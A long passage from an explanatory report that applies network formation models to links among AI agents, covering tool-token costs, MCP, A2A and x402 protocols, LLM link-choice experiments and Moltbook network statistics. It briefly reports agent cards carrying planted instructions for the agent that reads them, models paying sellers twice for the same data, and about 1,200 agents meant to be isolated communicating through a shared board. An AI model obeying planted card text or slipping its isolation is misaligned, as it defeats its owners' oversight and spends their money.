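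Even the dense groups may fail to form. Suppose there are two groups of 50, and any link, within a group or between groups, costs less than the value of reaching one agent. In the strict equilibrium, one agent bears the cost of links to the 49 others in its group. The members of the other group have no links among themselves, and each connects to the first group through a separate link. The connected network with the lowest total link cost would have 98 internal links and a single bridge. If a link between groups costs more than the value of reaching one agent but less than the value of reaching a whole group, which is when a bridge is most useful, no strict equilibrium exists.

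A small amount of decay restores local links but not triangles. Billand, Bravard and Sarangi (2010), in *The Insider-Outsider Model Reexamined*, consider two equal groups in which even a link within a group costs more than one agent is worth. When decay is low and a link between groups costs less than δ + (J − 1)δ², the same limit as in Proposition 1, every strict equilibrium with any links is a tree that connects everyone. These trees are stars, pairs of joined stars or close variants, so their paths are short. When decay is very slight, the pair of stars is joined at the centres, and this network is also efficient.

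### Link costs that rise with distance

In the islands model, all distant links cost the same. If costs instead rise gradually with distance, the model doesn't need predefined groups. Jackson and Rogers credit Carayol and Roux with discovering that models of this kind can produce small worlds. In *Self–organizing innovation networks*, Carayol and Roux (2005) place agents on a circle, where they gain knowledge from direct and indirect contacts. The cost of a link rises in proportion to its length, and agents are more likely to meet others who are close to them. Whether a small world emerges in the long run depends on how well knowledge survives being passed on, which is the role of δ in the connections model.

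*Knowledge Flows and the Geography of Networks* also combines the connections model with costs that grow with distance, and finds small worlds when knowledge passes moderately well between agents. Agents then cluster with others nearby, and a few maintain distant links. This fits the islands calculation, in which a small world forms only when δ is neither too low nor too high. When link costs also vary randomly between agents, some agents have many more links than others. This is closer to real networks than many simple models, where agents have similar numbers of links.

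How fast costs rise with distance matters too. *A Small World Threshold for Economic Network Formation* (Even-Dar and Kearns, 2006) places agents on a square grid, where links to adjacent agents are free. An agent can also buy a link to another agent r places away for a price proportional to r^α. Each agent wants to minimise what it spends plus its total network distance to all the others. If α is below 2, every equilibrium has a diameter below a fixed limit, however large the grid, but if α is above 2, the diameter grows with the grid.

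The threshold is 2 because the number of agents within a given distance on a flat grid grows with the square of that distance. Suppose u and v are d steps apart in the network. Since grid links are free, everyone within d/3 places of u on the grid is also within d/3 steps of it in the network, and there are on the order of d² such agents. A link to u would bring v at least d/3 steps closer to each of them, saving v on the order of d³ steps in total. If v hasn't bought the link, the link's price must be higher than that, so v must be at least on the order of d^(3/α) places from u on the grid.

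For α below 2, this means that u can reach agents much further away within d steps than the free links alone would allow. More agents are therefore close to u than first assumed, which makes a link to u even more valuable. Each repetition of the argument gives a larger neighbourhood around u, until it covers about half the agents. A link to u is then worth buying for an agent anywhere on the grid.

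For α above 2, long links are so expensive that the diameter grows with the number of agents, n. Even-Dar and Kearns prove that it grows at least in proportion to (√n)^((α−2)/(α+1)). For α = 3 this is n^(1/8), which doubles when the number of agents grows 256-fold. For α exactly 2, they prove neither that the diameter stays below a fixed limit nor that it grows as a power of n. In a three-dimensional grid the threshold would be 3 instead of 2.

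In a simulation, 10,000 agents on a 100-by-100 grid added or dropped one link at a time. The network's diameter quickly fell below 10 for α = 1 and α = 2 but stayed considerably higher for α = 3 and α = 4. At low α, messages also took short routes, only slightly longer than the diameter, when each agent forwarded them to the neighbour nearest the target on the grid.

The "small world" in the paper's title refers only to short paths. A square grid has no triangles, and Even-Dar and Kearns do not prove whether the purchased links create any, so clustering needs a separate explanation. Their threshold helps judge when distant links become too expensive to keep paths short in a large network.

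### Who builds the bridges

In the example with two islands of five, any of the 25 pairs of agents from different islands could build the bridge. Gallo (2009), in *Small world networks with segregation patterns and brokers*, criticises the islands model for not explaining why a particular agent would build it. He also argues that the model's networks have short paths and high clustering mainly because they are "overconnected", with complete islands and a few links between them. That fairly describes each island, but it needn't apply to the whole network. In the example with 100 agents, the network has only 4% of the possible links.

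In Gallo's own model, some agents know the whole network, while others see only links that involve their own community and have partial information about how many links agents elsewhere have. For a broad range of costs, the less informed agents link only within their community, and the well-informed ones form the links between communities. The result is a small world as long as enough communities have low-cost internal links. If all links cost the same and agents differ only in their knowledge, the model yields a small world only in trivial cases such as the complete network.

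Gallo finds that the well-informed agents don't always profit from their position. In a sparse community, they have almost exclusive access to the rest of the network and earn more than the other members. In a dense one, most members are directly linked to them and share the benefits without bearing the cost of the bridges. The same happens in the two islands of five, where the bridge builders earn 5.16 and everyone else earns 5.49.

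Agents may also be unable to choose particular partners. In *Strategic Random Networks* (Golub and Livne, 2010), agents decide only how much to socialise, and each link then forms by chance. They value both friends and friends of friends. If the value of friends of friends is below a threshold that depends on costs, each agent has only a few friends and the network breaks into pieces. Just above the threshold, each agent's number of friends grows with the square root of the population, and any two agents are at most three steps apart. When all agents are alike, each pair is equally likely to link, so a common friend doesn't raise two agents' chance of linking. Crossing the threshold therefore produces short paths without the extra clustering of a small world.

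*Anonymous Network Formation* (Arieli, Baumann and Hann-Caruthers, 2026) applies the same idea to Bala and Goyal's two-way game with decay. Agents can't tell each other apart and choose only how many links to buy, and the links go to random partners. If a link costs more than an agent gains by bringing someone from two steps away to one, but less than a direct contact is worth, each agent in a large population of n buys roughly √n links. Any two agents are then almost certainly within two steps of each other. The network is again essentially random, with no tendency to form triangles.

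Adding islands, or separate communities, changes this. In Arieli and colleagues' model, agents can tell only whether another agent belongs to their own community. A link within a community costs less than the benefit of bringing an agent from two steps away to one, while a link to another community costs more than a direct contact is worth. In equilibrium, an agent's number of internal links grows in proportion to the size of its community, n, while its number of external links grows only with the logarithm of n.

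With benefits of δ = 0.8 per step and an internal cost of 0.1, the formula implies that each agent buys links to 37.5% of its community. Two members are linked if either has bought a link to the other, which happens for 61% of pairs. In large communities, external links are too few to affect clustering much, so it is also about 0.61. With 20 communities of equal size, a random network with the same number of links would have clustering of about 0.03. Agents can create high clustering without fully linking their communities or even choosing their partners, as long as they know who belongs to their group.

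Anonymity leads to many more bridges. In the islands model, one bridge was enough for two islands because the other agents could see it and rely on it. Anonymous agents can't divide the work this way, so each forms its own external links. A link into another community brings most of that community's members within two steps, and adding more links remains worthwhile until nearly all of them are that close. The share still further away shrinks exponentially with the number of links, so each agent needs on the order of log n links. The total number of bridges between two communities therefore grows at least as fast as n log n.

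### Agents that want to be go-betweens

Short paths can also arise when all links cost the same, if agents care more about their position than about whom they can reach. In *Why are there six degrees of separation in a social network?* (Samoylenko, Aleja and colleagues, 2022), an agent pays c for each link, and the other agent can't refuse it. Agents gain by being on the shortest paths between others. Each pair of agents creates a benefit that shrinks with the distance between them. The benefit is split equally among the shortest paths between the pair, and every intermediary on a path receives that path's full share.

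They argue that an equilibrium can't contain many agents that are all more than two steps from each other. If x such agents existed, any one of them could link to the other x − 1 and become the only agent linked to both members of every pair among them. The number of pairs grows with the square of x, while the cost of the links grows in proportion to x. Suppose that a pair two steps apart creates a benefit of 1/2 and that a link costs 3. Linking to all the others is then profitable when x is more than 14, so an equilibrium can have at most 14 such agents, regardless of the network's size.

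Every other agent must then be within two steps of one of these few agents, so in a large network some agent has a very high degree. Samoylenko and colleagues show that this hub is at most three steps from any other agent. If an agent were further away, the hub would gain by linking to it and becoming its go-between with all the hub's neighbours. Any two agents are therefore at most six steps apart, going through the hub. Samoylenko and colleagues state that the diameter is exactly six, but their argument only shows that it can't be more.

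They also analyse a simpler process in which agents add links but never remove them. If each pair of agents creates a benefit of 1 divided by the distance between them and a link costs 3, having one agent with ten links at the start is enough to keep the final diameter at six or below. They acknowledge that the final network isn't necessarily an equilibrium, because some agents might do better by dropping links.

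Samoylenko and colleagues' result explains short paths without groups or uneven costs, but it doesn't explain clustering. They show that a diameter of six is compatible with high clustering, but not that agents seeking to be go-betweens will produce that clustering. An agent gains nothing as a go-between for two neighbours that are already linked, so this motive alone gives agents no reason to close triangles.

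## Who chooses and pays for links between AI agents

The link games assume that agents choose and pay for their own links, act for their own benefit, gain from indirect links and can rewire freely. In the connections and islands models, both agents must also consent to a link. Few AI agents in 2026 meet all of these assumptions. Usually a developer or a company chooses and pays for the links, and the agent decides only which ones to use for a given task. The islands model still applies with companies as the players, but some of its predictions change.

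### What a link costs

An agent's language model has to read a tool's definition to use it, including a description and the inputs the tool accepts. Definitions take up tokens, the word fragments in which AI companies measure and price text. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) explains that a model retains nothing between requests, so the agent's software normally resends the definitions each time.

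Anthropic's *Tool search tool* puts the tool definitions for a typical set of five MCP servers at about 55,000 tokens. Arcade, a company that connects agents to tools, reproduces Anthropic's breakdown, in which GitHub's 35 tools take about 26,000 tokens and Splunk's two take about 2,000. One link can therefore use 13 times as many tokens as another under the same protocol. At PayPal, tool definitions once filled 140,200 tokens, or 70% of the model's context window (the text it can take in at once), according to *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026).

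*Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla et al., 2026) lists a price of $2 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5, or $0.20 for text the provider has cached from an earlier call. At these prices, the five servers add 11 cents to each call without caching and 1.1 cents with it. According to its release notes, the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes caching easier because servers now return their tools in a fixed order and indicate how long the list stays valid.

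Space in an agent's context window can matter more than money. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) argues that the main problem with large tool sets is the limited context window. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), 98 tool definitions filled 60% to 73% of the window of small models running on laptops, although the models never called 39 of the tools. Anthropic also warns that Claude gets worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from. The cost of another link thus depends on how many the agent already has, whereas in the games every link has the same cost.

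The service doesn't have this limit, because it doesn't have to read a description of every agent that calls it. Since July 2026, any copy of an MCP server can answer any request, so an operator can serve more agents by running more copies. This makes hubs more likely among services than among the agents that use them.

Developers can reduce token use, but usually by adding delay or infrastructure. With tool search, the model looks up the few tools it needs instead of reading every definition. PayPal's version cut the definitions from 140,200 tokens to 1,300, but each search took 572 milliseconds on average. Alternatively, the agent can write a program that calls the tools. In an example from Anthropic, this cut token use from 150,000 to 2,000, but the program needs a secure environment to run in. Requests to other agents can take much longer than a tool search. By default, an agent that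 sends a task over A2A waits until the task ends or needs more input (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*).

Fees per call are small so far. The x402 protocol lets an agent pay for a single web request with a stablecoin, a digital token tied to the dollar. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an API that charges 0.1 cents per call. Card payments can't work at that price because a standard card fee is 2.9% plus 30 cents (*The Web4 Agent Economy*, 2026).

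In *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), 12 models bought data through x402 to answer 76 research questions. Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of 0.7 cents per question on data and $2.20 on inference, the cost of running the model, so the seller's fee may be a tiny part of what a link costs. The much cheaper GPT-6 Luna averaged 1.1 cents on data and 1.5 cents on inference.

Integration is mostly one-time work. According to Anthropic, developers had to write a custom connection for each pairing of agent and tool before the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Connecting 20 agents to 30 tools took 600 integrations. With a shared protocol it takes 50, one per agent and one per tool. MCP's maintainers report that implementers spend most of their integration time on authorization.

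Links also expose agents to attack. Ghumare describes fake A2A cards that copy a trusted agent's card but change the address, and cards whose text contains instructions for the agent that reads them. A digital signature shows that nobody has altered a card since its owner signed it, but the client still has to decide whether to trust the owner.

| Cost | Who bears it | Is it higher for links to outsiders? |
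|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Whoever pays the agent's model bill | No, the same text costs the same |
| Delay | The user, and any agent waiting for the result | Depends on the service |
| Fees per call | The client whose money the agent spends | Usually, since colleagues rarely charge each other |
| Integration | Developers on both sides | Yes, but less so with a shared protocol |
| Permissions | Users and administrators | Yes |
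| Security exposure | The agent's owner, and owners of anything it can reach | Yes |

### Who pays

AI agents generally spend someone else's money. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the client supplied the budget and the agent chose the sellers. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a standard for purchases by agents, a user either approves a specific purchase or signs constraints within which the agent may buy on its own.

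An agent may have no reason to limit its links. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), models run a simulated online business where tool calls are free, so the score leaves out what the deployer pays for them. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with the most assets, while Fable 5 came second with 60% fewer calls. In the connections model, an agent that bore no link costs would link to every other agent. Real agents don't, partly because developers limit their tools and budgets. The link cost in the games therefore best matches the cost that the developer or owner considers.

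Sometimes a third-party company, called a facilitator, submits an x402 payment to a blockchain and covers the network fee. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million payments over 280 days on Base, one of the blockchains that x402 uses, and estimate that repeating them would cost facilitators about $355,583. That is 0.26 cents per payment, more than the price of a 0.1-cent call. Because facilitators cover the fee, creating payments that serve no purpose costs almost nothing. Ling and colleagues classify 21% of the payments as fictitious and another 64% as internal to a cluster of linked accounts, so payment counts are a poor measure of how many real links agents have bought.

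### Whose interests the links serve

AI agents are supposed to judge for their owners whether a link is worth its cost, and some do it badly. Chen and colleagues gave 12 models 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, some of which asked the agent to pay again for data it had already bought. The models paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. The budgets were small and each model attempted each task only once, but differences this large suggest that predictions based on rational choice will fit some models much better than others.

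A company that runs several agents cares about their total output, so it should accept a link that costs one agent more than that agent gains, provided the other agents' gains exceed the loss. The efficient network is therefore a better prediction of the links inside a company than the pairwise stable one.

When companies choose links for all their agents, they may build more bridges between companies than the agents would build acting for themselves. In the earlier example with two islands of five agents, two agents acting for themselves would build a bridge only if it cost each of them less than 3.36, even though the bridge gives each island a total gain of 14.11. If each island is a company, both companies will want the bridge as long as it costs each company less than 14.11.

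Selfish companies therefore build the efficient bridge at a cost of 5, although selfish agents wouldn't. At a cost of 0.9, the companies build two bridges, which is also the efficient number, while the agents would build only one. The companies' choices match the efficient outcome exactly here because there are only two companies and they are alike. With a third company, a bridge between two of them could also benefit the third, and neither builder would count that benefit.

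### What agents gain from indirect links

In the connections model, an agent benefits from its neighbour's neighbours without doing anything more, and the neighbour passes those benefits on for free. By contrast, in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the program that runs the agent, called the host, opens a separate connection to each server. According to MCP's architecture guide, servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. If an agent uses both GitHub and Slack, the GitHub server gains nothing from being two steps away from Slack. The agent may still benefit from the databases and services behind each server.

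A2A comes closer to the model because the agent that receives a task can delegate parts of it to others. However, the caller can't see the other agent's tools or plans, so it can't be sure of reaching the agents behind it. Suppose a company considers linking its agent to one of a vendor's five agents. With δ = 0.8, the link is worth 3.36 to the company's agent if the vendor's agent passes tasks on to the other four, and 0.8 if it doesn't.

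Relaying information also costs the intermediary money. In Anthropic's example, an agent copies the transcript of a two-hour meeting from one service to another. The text passes through the model twice, which can add 50,000 tokens, or about 10 cents at Sonnet 5.5's uncached input price. An intermediary that gains nothing from the task has reason to refuse it or charge for it.

Benefits probably fade with distance, because each handover can fail. If each handover succeeds with probability δ and failures are independent, a task that needs t handovers succeeds with probability δ^t, the same formula as in the connections model. Lee and colleagues make a similar calculation for skills, which are files of instructions that an agent can load when needed. If an agent needs four skills and loads each with probability 0.6, it loads all four only 13% of the time. Lee and colleagues note that the result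 would change if the agent could recover from mistakes or if its loading decisions were not independent. These numbers are illustrative, and predicting how a real network behaves would require measured ones.

An agent further along a chain may be able to help with a task but lack the permission it needs. AP2's current version doesn't cover the transfer of a user's payment authority from one shopping agent to another. In A2A, an agent that needs approval can pass the request back up the chain, but every agent along the way can read any credentials that return through it. For tasks that require payment or private data, agents more than one step away may therefore provide almost no benefit, which corresponds to a value of 1 for Jackson and Rogers's cut-off D.

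Such a cut-off makes islands denser but bridges rarer. With no benefit from indirect links, an agent will link to a colleague whenever the cost is below δ, instead of below δ − δ². But a link to an outsider is also worth only δ, because it no longer gives access to the outsider's colleagues. With δ = 0.8, c = 0.1 and C = 1, five colleagues would all link to each other, and none would build a bridge for its own benefit. The result is highly clustered groups with no paths between them.

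### Who has to agree

Whether a link needs the other agent's consent varies widely. An x402 seller, for example, posts a price and gives the data to any agent that pays it. This resembles Bala and Goyal's one-way game, but it shouldn't produce their wheel, a ring that works only if each agent passes on everything it receives. A seller of stock prices doesn't pass on what it bought from others, so each buyer needs its own link to every seller it uses.

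With A2A, any client can read an agent's public card, but the agent can require authentication and reject a task. This is close to the two-sided consent of the connections model, except that the client wants access to the vendor's agents, while the vendor typically wants to be paid.

Payment can therefore affect whether a link forms at all. If a link gives the client company a benefit of 14.11, gives the vendor none and costs each of them C, the vendor will refuse it without a fee. If the client can pay the vendor, both can gain when C is below about 7. As Ghumare notes, A2A leaves payment to a separate protocol, so companies need AP2, x402 or an ordinary contract to arrange the fee.

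An MCP link can need the consent of more than two parties. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists the user, the host, the clients, the servers, the authorization servers and the systems behind them, which may belong to different organisations. The host handles the user's consent and controls which connections the agent may open. In a pairwise stable network, two agents that both want a link always have one, but with MCP an administrator or a cautious user can block it. Real networks may therefore have fewer bridges between organisations than the model predicts, because these links need the most approvals.

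### Who can change the links

Most agents choose their links from a list that someone else has written. With Anthropic's tool search, a developer supplies definitions of up to 10,000 tools, and the model retrieves up to five at a time by default. The model can change which listed tools it uses but can't add new ones. An agent has even less choice when a developer fixes the steps of a workflow in advance. Vendors also influence the options, because the default settings of coding tools such as Claude Code determine which tool and skill descriptions the model sees.

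An orchestrator decides which agents in its team work together, often by creating subagents for one job. These links may last only minutes, and the subagents rarely choose them. Network formation games are used to study which links survive once everyone has had a chance to change them, but a team that exists for a single task may never reach that point.

Agents have more freedom when they can discover each other. An A2A agent publishes its card at a standard web address, so any agent that knows the domain can find it. For private or closely connected agents, Agentic Portal's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes direct configuration, in which a developer supplies the card or its address. Agents can also search a registry, which is a list of cards. A2A doesn't define a standard registry, and a client still needs a model or a routing table to match a task to an agent's skills. According to Google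 Cloud's *Call an agent using its registry A2A endpoint*, an agent needs one permission to find others in Google's registry and another to call them.

A catalogue of services can offer agents much less choice than its length suggests. Ling and colleagues examined Coinbase's catalogue of services that accept x402 payments. Its 25,163 listings for Base had only 811 distinct payment recipients, and two mass producers of listings accounted for 77% of the catalogue, so an agent that picked at random would mostly find duplicates. Of the 910 websites that hosted the listed services, 52% still responded with a request for payment.

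Changing links can also be expensive. A2A's first stable version broke software written for the previous one, and the matching JavaScript kit came out four months later. A company may keep an old link even if a better partner exists, because replacing it would take weeks of work. The games leave out this inertia.

Links can also form without a designer choosing them or anyone paying for them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate communicated through a shared message board.

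### Where islands survive

Agents within one company are the clearest case of an island. One administrator can approve both ends of a link, the agents often share files and logins, and nobody has to negotiate a contract. A vendor's platform can also form an island, even if its agents belong to different companies. Google Cloud's *JSON schemas* describes how owners register agents and MCP servers in one registry, where others on the platform can search for them. An agent may belong to both a company island and a platform island, which the islands model doesn't allow.

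Agents on an island form triangles only if c is below δ − δ². If an agent gains 80 cents per job from reaching a colleague directly and 64 cents from reaching it through an intermediary, a direct link is worthwhile if it costs less than 16 cents per job. Google's registry limits an agent card to 10 kilobytes, or roughly 2,500 tokens. At Sonnet 5.5's prices, reading a card of that size over a job with 20 model calls would cost about 1.6 cents with caching and 10 cents without it. A link with as many definitions as GitHub's would cost about 16.4 cents even with caching, slightly above the 16-cent threshold.

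These figures exclude the cost of the messages themselves, but they suggest that links between colleagues can easily be cheap enough for triangles. A good orchestrator may be the greater obstacle, because it reduces the benefit of linking colleagues directly. If it passes on 95% of the value of a direct link, the threshold for adding one drops from 16 cents to 4, and a star becomes more attractive.

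Shared protocols reduce the cost of outside links more than inside links, because they save integration work and outside links typically need more of it. The token cost is the same for both. In the example with two islands of five, suppose every link costs 0.1 in tokens and a bridge costs another 0.9 for integration and permissions. A bridge then costs ten times as much as a local link. If a protocol cuts the extra cost from 0.9 to 0.15, the ratio falls to 2.5.

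A lower ratio doesn't necessarily make the network more like a small world. In the original islands model, where agents act in their own interest, the number of bridges in this example rises from one to five. Paths get shorter, but clustering falls from 0.92 to 0.60, while clustering in a random network rises from 0.42 to 0.50. If the extra cost drops below 0.06, every agent links to every other and the islands disappear. A protocol helps create a small world if outside links previously cost too much to form, but it can destroy one by making them cost almost as little as inside links.

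Authorization and trust may prevent this, since neither MCP nor A2A removes the need to decide which outsiders to deal with. The table shows what the islands model's conditions imply for each case.

| Case | Main condition | Predicted network |
|---|---|---|
| Agents using tools through MCP | Servers gain nothing from each other | Stars around agents that overlap at popular servers, with no triangles |
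| Agents in one company, when relaying loses a lot | c below δ − δ² | Everyone linked to everyone |
| Agents in one company with a good orchestrator | c above δ − δ² | Star |
| Companies linked by A2A, whose agents pass tasks on | Cheap inside links, and bridges worth their higher cost | Small world |
| Companies linked by A2A, whose agents answer only for themselves | C above the value of one outside agent | Separate dense groups |
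| Agents buying data through x402 | Sellers don't pass on other sellers' data | Stars around popular sellers, with no triangles |

The predictions for dense groups also hold only up to a certain group size. If agents treat each colleague as a tool, every agent in a fully linked company of 200 would have 199 tools, far more than the 30 to 50 at which Anthropic warns that accuracy suffers. Tool search raises that limit, but a large company will more likely divide its agents into teams, each with its own dense links. The teams would then be the islands, and the company would need bridges between them.

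## The networks that AI agents have formed

Language models that choose their own links tend to pick popular agents, similar agents and friends of friends. On Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, paths are short and local clustering is far higher than in a random network. This looks like a small-world network, but part of the pattern comes from a few hubs. None of the studies that measured clustering also varied link costs, so they can't show whether those costs produced the clustering.

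### Choosing links from a list

Papachristou and Yuan (2024), in *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, described a set of agents to several language models and asked which ones they would befriend. In the first test, 200 agents joined an empty network one at a time, and each newcomer could see the existing links. All the models favoured agents with many links. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a stronger preference for them than GPT-3.5 did and tended to choose the best-connected agents, so their networks looked more like stars.

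The second test started with 50 agents in two groups, with many links inside each group and few between them. The agents preferred to link to those with whom they shared more neighbours, so most new links fell within a group and clustering rose. In the third test, each agent had a hobby, a favourite colour and a location, and could form up to five links. Agents tended to link to others like themselves, and a shared favourite colour mattered about as much as a shared hobby.

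For the small-world test, Papachristou and Yuan adapted the Watts–Strogatz construction, which rewires links to random partners. They placed 10 to 100 agents on a ring, selected a quarter, a half or three quarters of the links for rewiring, and had a language model choose the new partners. Path length grew with the logarithm of the number of agents, as it does in small-world networks. Clustering was somewhat higher than with random rewiring, though the statistical evidence for this was weak.

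Some of this clustering is already in the ring before the models make any choices. Under the (1 − p)³ rule for the original construction, about 42% of the ring's triangles survive when a quarter of the links are rewired, but less than 2% survive when three quarters are. At the highest rewiring rate, the clustering beyond what random rewiring produces must therefore come mostly from the models' choices, probably from their preference for friends of friends.

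Papachristou and Yuan also tested models on real networks by removing one of a person's friends and asking a model to choose a new friend from a list that included the removed friend. They estimated how much weight the models gave to similarity, shared friends and popularity. On a Facebook network from Caltech, GPT-4o mini gave similarity a weight of 2.13, shared friends 0.44 and popularity 0.34. Claude 3.5 Sonnet weighted them almost equally, at 0.55, 0.55 and 0.46. In a company's phone network, the models tended to choose people who were different, which Papachristou and Yuan attribute to employees seeking links with managers. Both the model and the setting can therefore change which links form.

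All of these tests limited the number of links, but none attached a cost to them. In one variation, the chosen agent had to confirm the link, and the agent always did. Agents have little reason to refuse a link that has no cost, so this result doesn't show how they would behave in the connections model, where a link has a cost for both agents.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) report the largest experiment of this kind in *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems*. They collected more than a million decisions from versions of Gemini, ChatGPT, Llama and Claude. Each network grew from four agents to 1,500. Each new agent saw 10 or 50 randomly selected members, how many links each had and, in some runs, one attribute such as age or political orientation. It then had to link to exactly two, three or five of them, depending on the run.

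The models again favoured members with many links. When they also had information about an attribute, they favoured members who shared it, and the network split into communities. Political and religious labels divided the network most, while age and gender had milder effects.

These links were also free. A uniform cost per link would have made no difference, because each newcomer had to form a fixed number of links. An experiment testing the islands model would have to make links to some partners cost more than links to others, and let agents refuse links.

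*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) came closer to including a link cost. Its testbed had 100 agents, which answered questions together or debated the answers. One agent sent another a message arguing for a connection, and the recipient decided how many tokens, how many extra rounds of conversation and how much reasoning effort to devote to the connection. But the agents bore no cost for using these resources. The software also rescaled their decisions so that every step added the same total amount of communication. The agents could divide this fixed budget between partners, but couldn't save any of it by having fewer links.

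The experiment had two types of agent, which differed in language model or assigned role. Types that already received a lot of communication became more likely to receive new links. Part of this effect came from the software, which offered agents of the more prominent type more often. Stronger models usually became more central than weaker ones from the same family, but some assigned roles put weaker models at the centre.

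*ToMPO* (2025) uses a setting closer to an economic game. Agents propose mutual links, see everyone's provisional proposals and then finalise their own. They next choose how much effort to make to maximise their payoff. The purpose is to train models to make better strategic decisions, not to compare the networks that form at different link prices.

### Agents that can contact anyone

A model choosing from a list that shows only each candidate's popularity and politics has little else to base its choice on, so the list itself can influence the result. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by letting 50 agents contact anyone they liked. Each agent had a fixed persona and a memory but no task, and could use a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. The researchers ran the simulation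 ten times from the same starting point.

Agents contacted many others in the first hours, then let most of these contacts lapse. On average, an agent had 3.2 lasting partners, defined as agents it had been in contact with for at least seven hours in a row. The contact networks had a small-world index of 2.8. This index is the ratio of a network's clustering to that of a random network, divided by the same ratio for path length. A value well above 1 indicates a small world.

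This is the clearest case of language models forming a small world without starting from a ring or a list. The effect is modest, but networks of 50 agents can't score very high, because random networks of that size already have considerable clustering. The comparison also ignored differences in how many links each agent had, so a few agents with very many links could account for some of the clustering.

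Similarity mattered much less than in the earlier experiments that gave models a list of attributes. Agents had no preference for others from the same region, and similar scores on personality tests didn't predict which pairs would last. But pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions when they first met were 1.24 times as likely as average to become lasting partners. Alisch and colleagues think the lists explain why the earlier experiments found a strong preference for similar agents.

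The number of lasting partners per agent varied widely with the language model. The main runs used Qwen3.5. Agents had an average of 2.6 lasting partners with Llama 4 Scout, 23 with GLM-4.5-Air, and 39 of a possible 49 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Gemini network is too dense to be a small world, because at least 80% of all possible links exist and its clustering can therefore be at most 1.26 times the random level.

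Alisch and colleagues didn't charge for contact in any of these runs, and only the model changed between the Qwen and Gemini worlds. An economist who saw only the finished networks might still conclude that links cost much more in the Qwen world. Limits on an agent's time and memory could act as a hidden cost, but the experiment didn't test this by varying them.

### Measurements of Moltbook

Moltbook, which launched in January 2026, is a discussion site like Reddit, except that AI agents write the posts and comments while people watch. Most studies of it count two agents as linked if one has replied to the other's post or comment.

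Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, analysed the first three and a half days. The network had 5,981 agents and 63,246 links, which gives a mean degree of 21.1. The mean path length was 2.91, local clustering was 0.470 and global clustering was 0.043. Holtz didn't compare these values with a random network, but the comparison is easy to make:

random clustering ≈ 21.1 / 5,981 ≈ 0.0035

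random path length ≈ ln 5,981 / ln 21.1 ≈ 2.85

Moltbook's paths were therefore about as short as those in a random network. Its clustering was about 130 times the random level by the local measure and 12 times by the global one. The network meets the usual definition of a small world by either measure.

Two other studies reported different values. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used data from about five days after the launch, when the network had grown to 22,021 agents. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller sample of 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments. Its reported density and mean degree imply a network of about 380 agents. The random values in the table follow from each network's size and number of links.

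| Study | Agents | Mean path length | Random path length | Local clustering | Random clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 5,981 | 2.91 | 2.85 | 0.470 | 0.0035 |
| Li and colleagues | 22,021 | 2.39 | 3.5 | 0.542 | 0.0008 |
| Ting and colleagues | About 380 | 3.44 | 4.2 | 0.109 | 0.011 |

Ting and colleagues describe their clustering as low and call the network a small world because its paths are short. A small world also needs much more clustering than a random network, and theirs has about ten times as much. Their clustering may be so far below the other two values because their sample is small. A triangle appears in the data only if the sample includes all three of its links, so missing many links tends to lower the measured clustering.

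### Hubs and one-way links

In Holtz's data, local clustering on Moltbook is 11 times global clustering because a few agents comment far more than the rest. Agents replied to 11.7 others on average, but the median agent replied to only one. Suppose two prolific commenters have replied to each other and both comment on a newcomer's post. If the newcomer has no other links, its local clustering is 1, even though it has never replied to anyone. Many such newcomers raise local clustering but barely affect global clustering, as in the earlier example with two hubs.

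Holtz found that agents with many links were mostly linked to agents with few, and so did Li and colleagues. In this hub-and-spoke pattern, agents with few links connect to hubs and seldom to each other. This helps explain why paths in Li and colleagues' network are shorter than in a random network. The largest hub in that network had 16,879 links. If each led to a different agent, that hub alone would put about 59% of all pairs of agents within two steps of each other.

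Most of the links also ran only one way. In Holtz's data, 19.7% of links were reciprocated, and in Li and colleagues' data, 12.9% were. Holtz cites rates of 30% to 70% for some human social networks. Conversations were short too, with 93.5% of comments receiving no reply.

The path length of 2.91 was calculated as if every link ran both ways, so it exaggerates how easily one agent can affect another. Ting and colleagues' network of about 380 agents, for example, has only five separate parts if direction is ignored, but 366 if every agent in a part must be able to reach every other by following the links' direction. Nearly all of those 366 parts must therefore be single agents.

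### Comparison with networks that have the same hubs

A simple random network has no large hubs, so it is a poor null model for Moltbook. An invented forum with about as many agents and links as in Holtz's data illustrates the problem. Its 20 hubs are all linked to each other, and each of its 5,960 ordinary agents is linked only to ten hubs. The mean path length is about 2. Local clustering is 0.997, about 300 times the level in a simple random network, while global clustering is only 0.009.

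This forum is an extreme small world by the usual test, but its high clustering follows entirely from its agents' degrees and doesn't show that ordinary agents form close groups. Shuffling the links at random while keeping every agent's degree the same leaves local clustering at 0.997. The hubs have so many links that they must still connect to all the other hubs, and the ordinary agents have no links left for each other.

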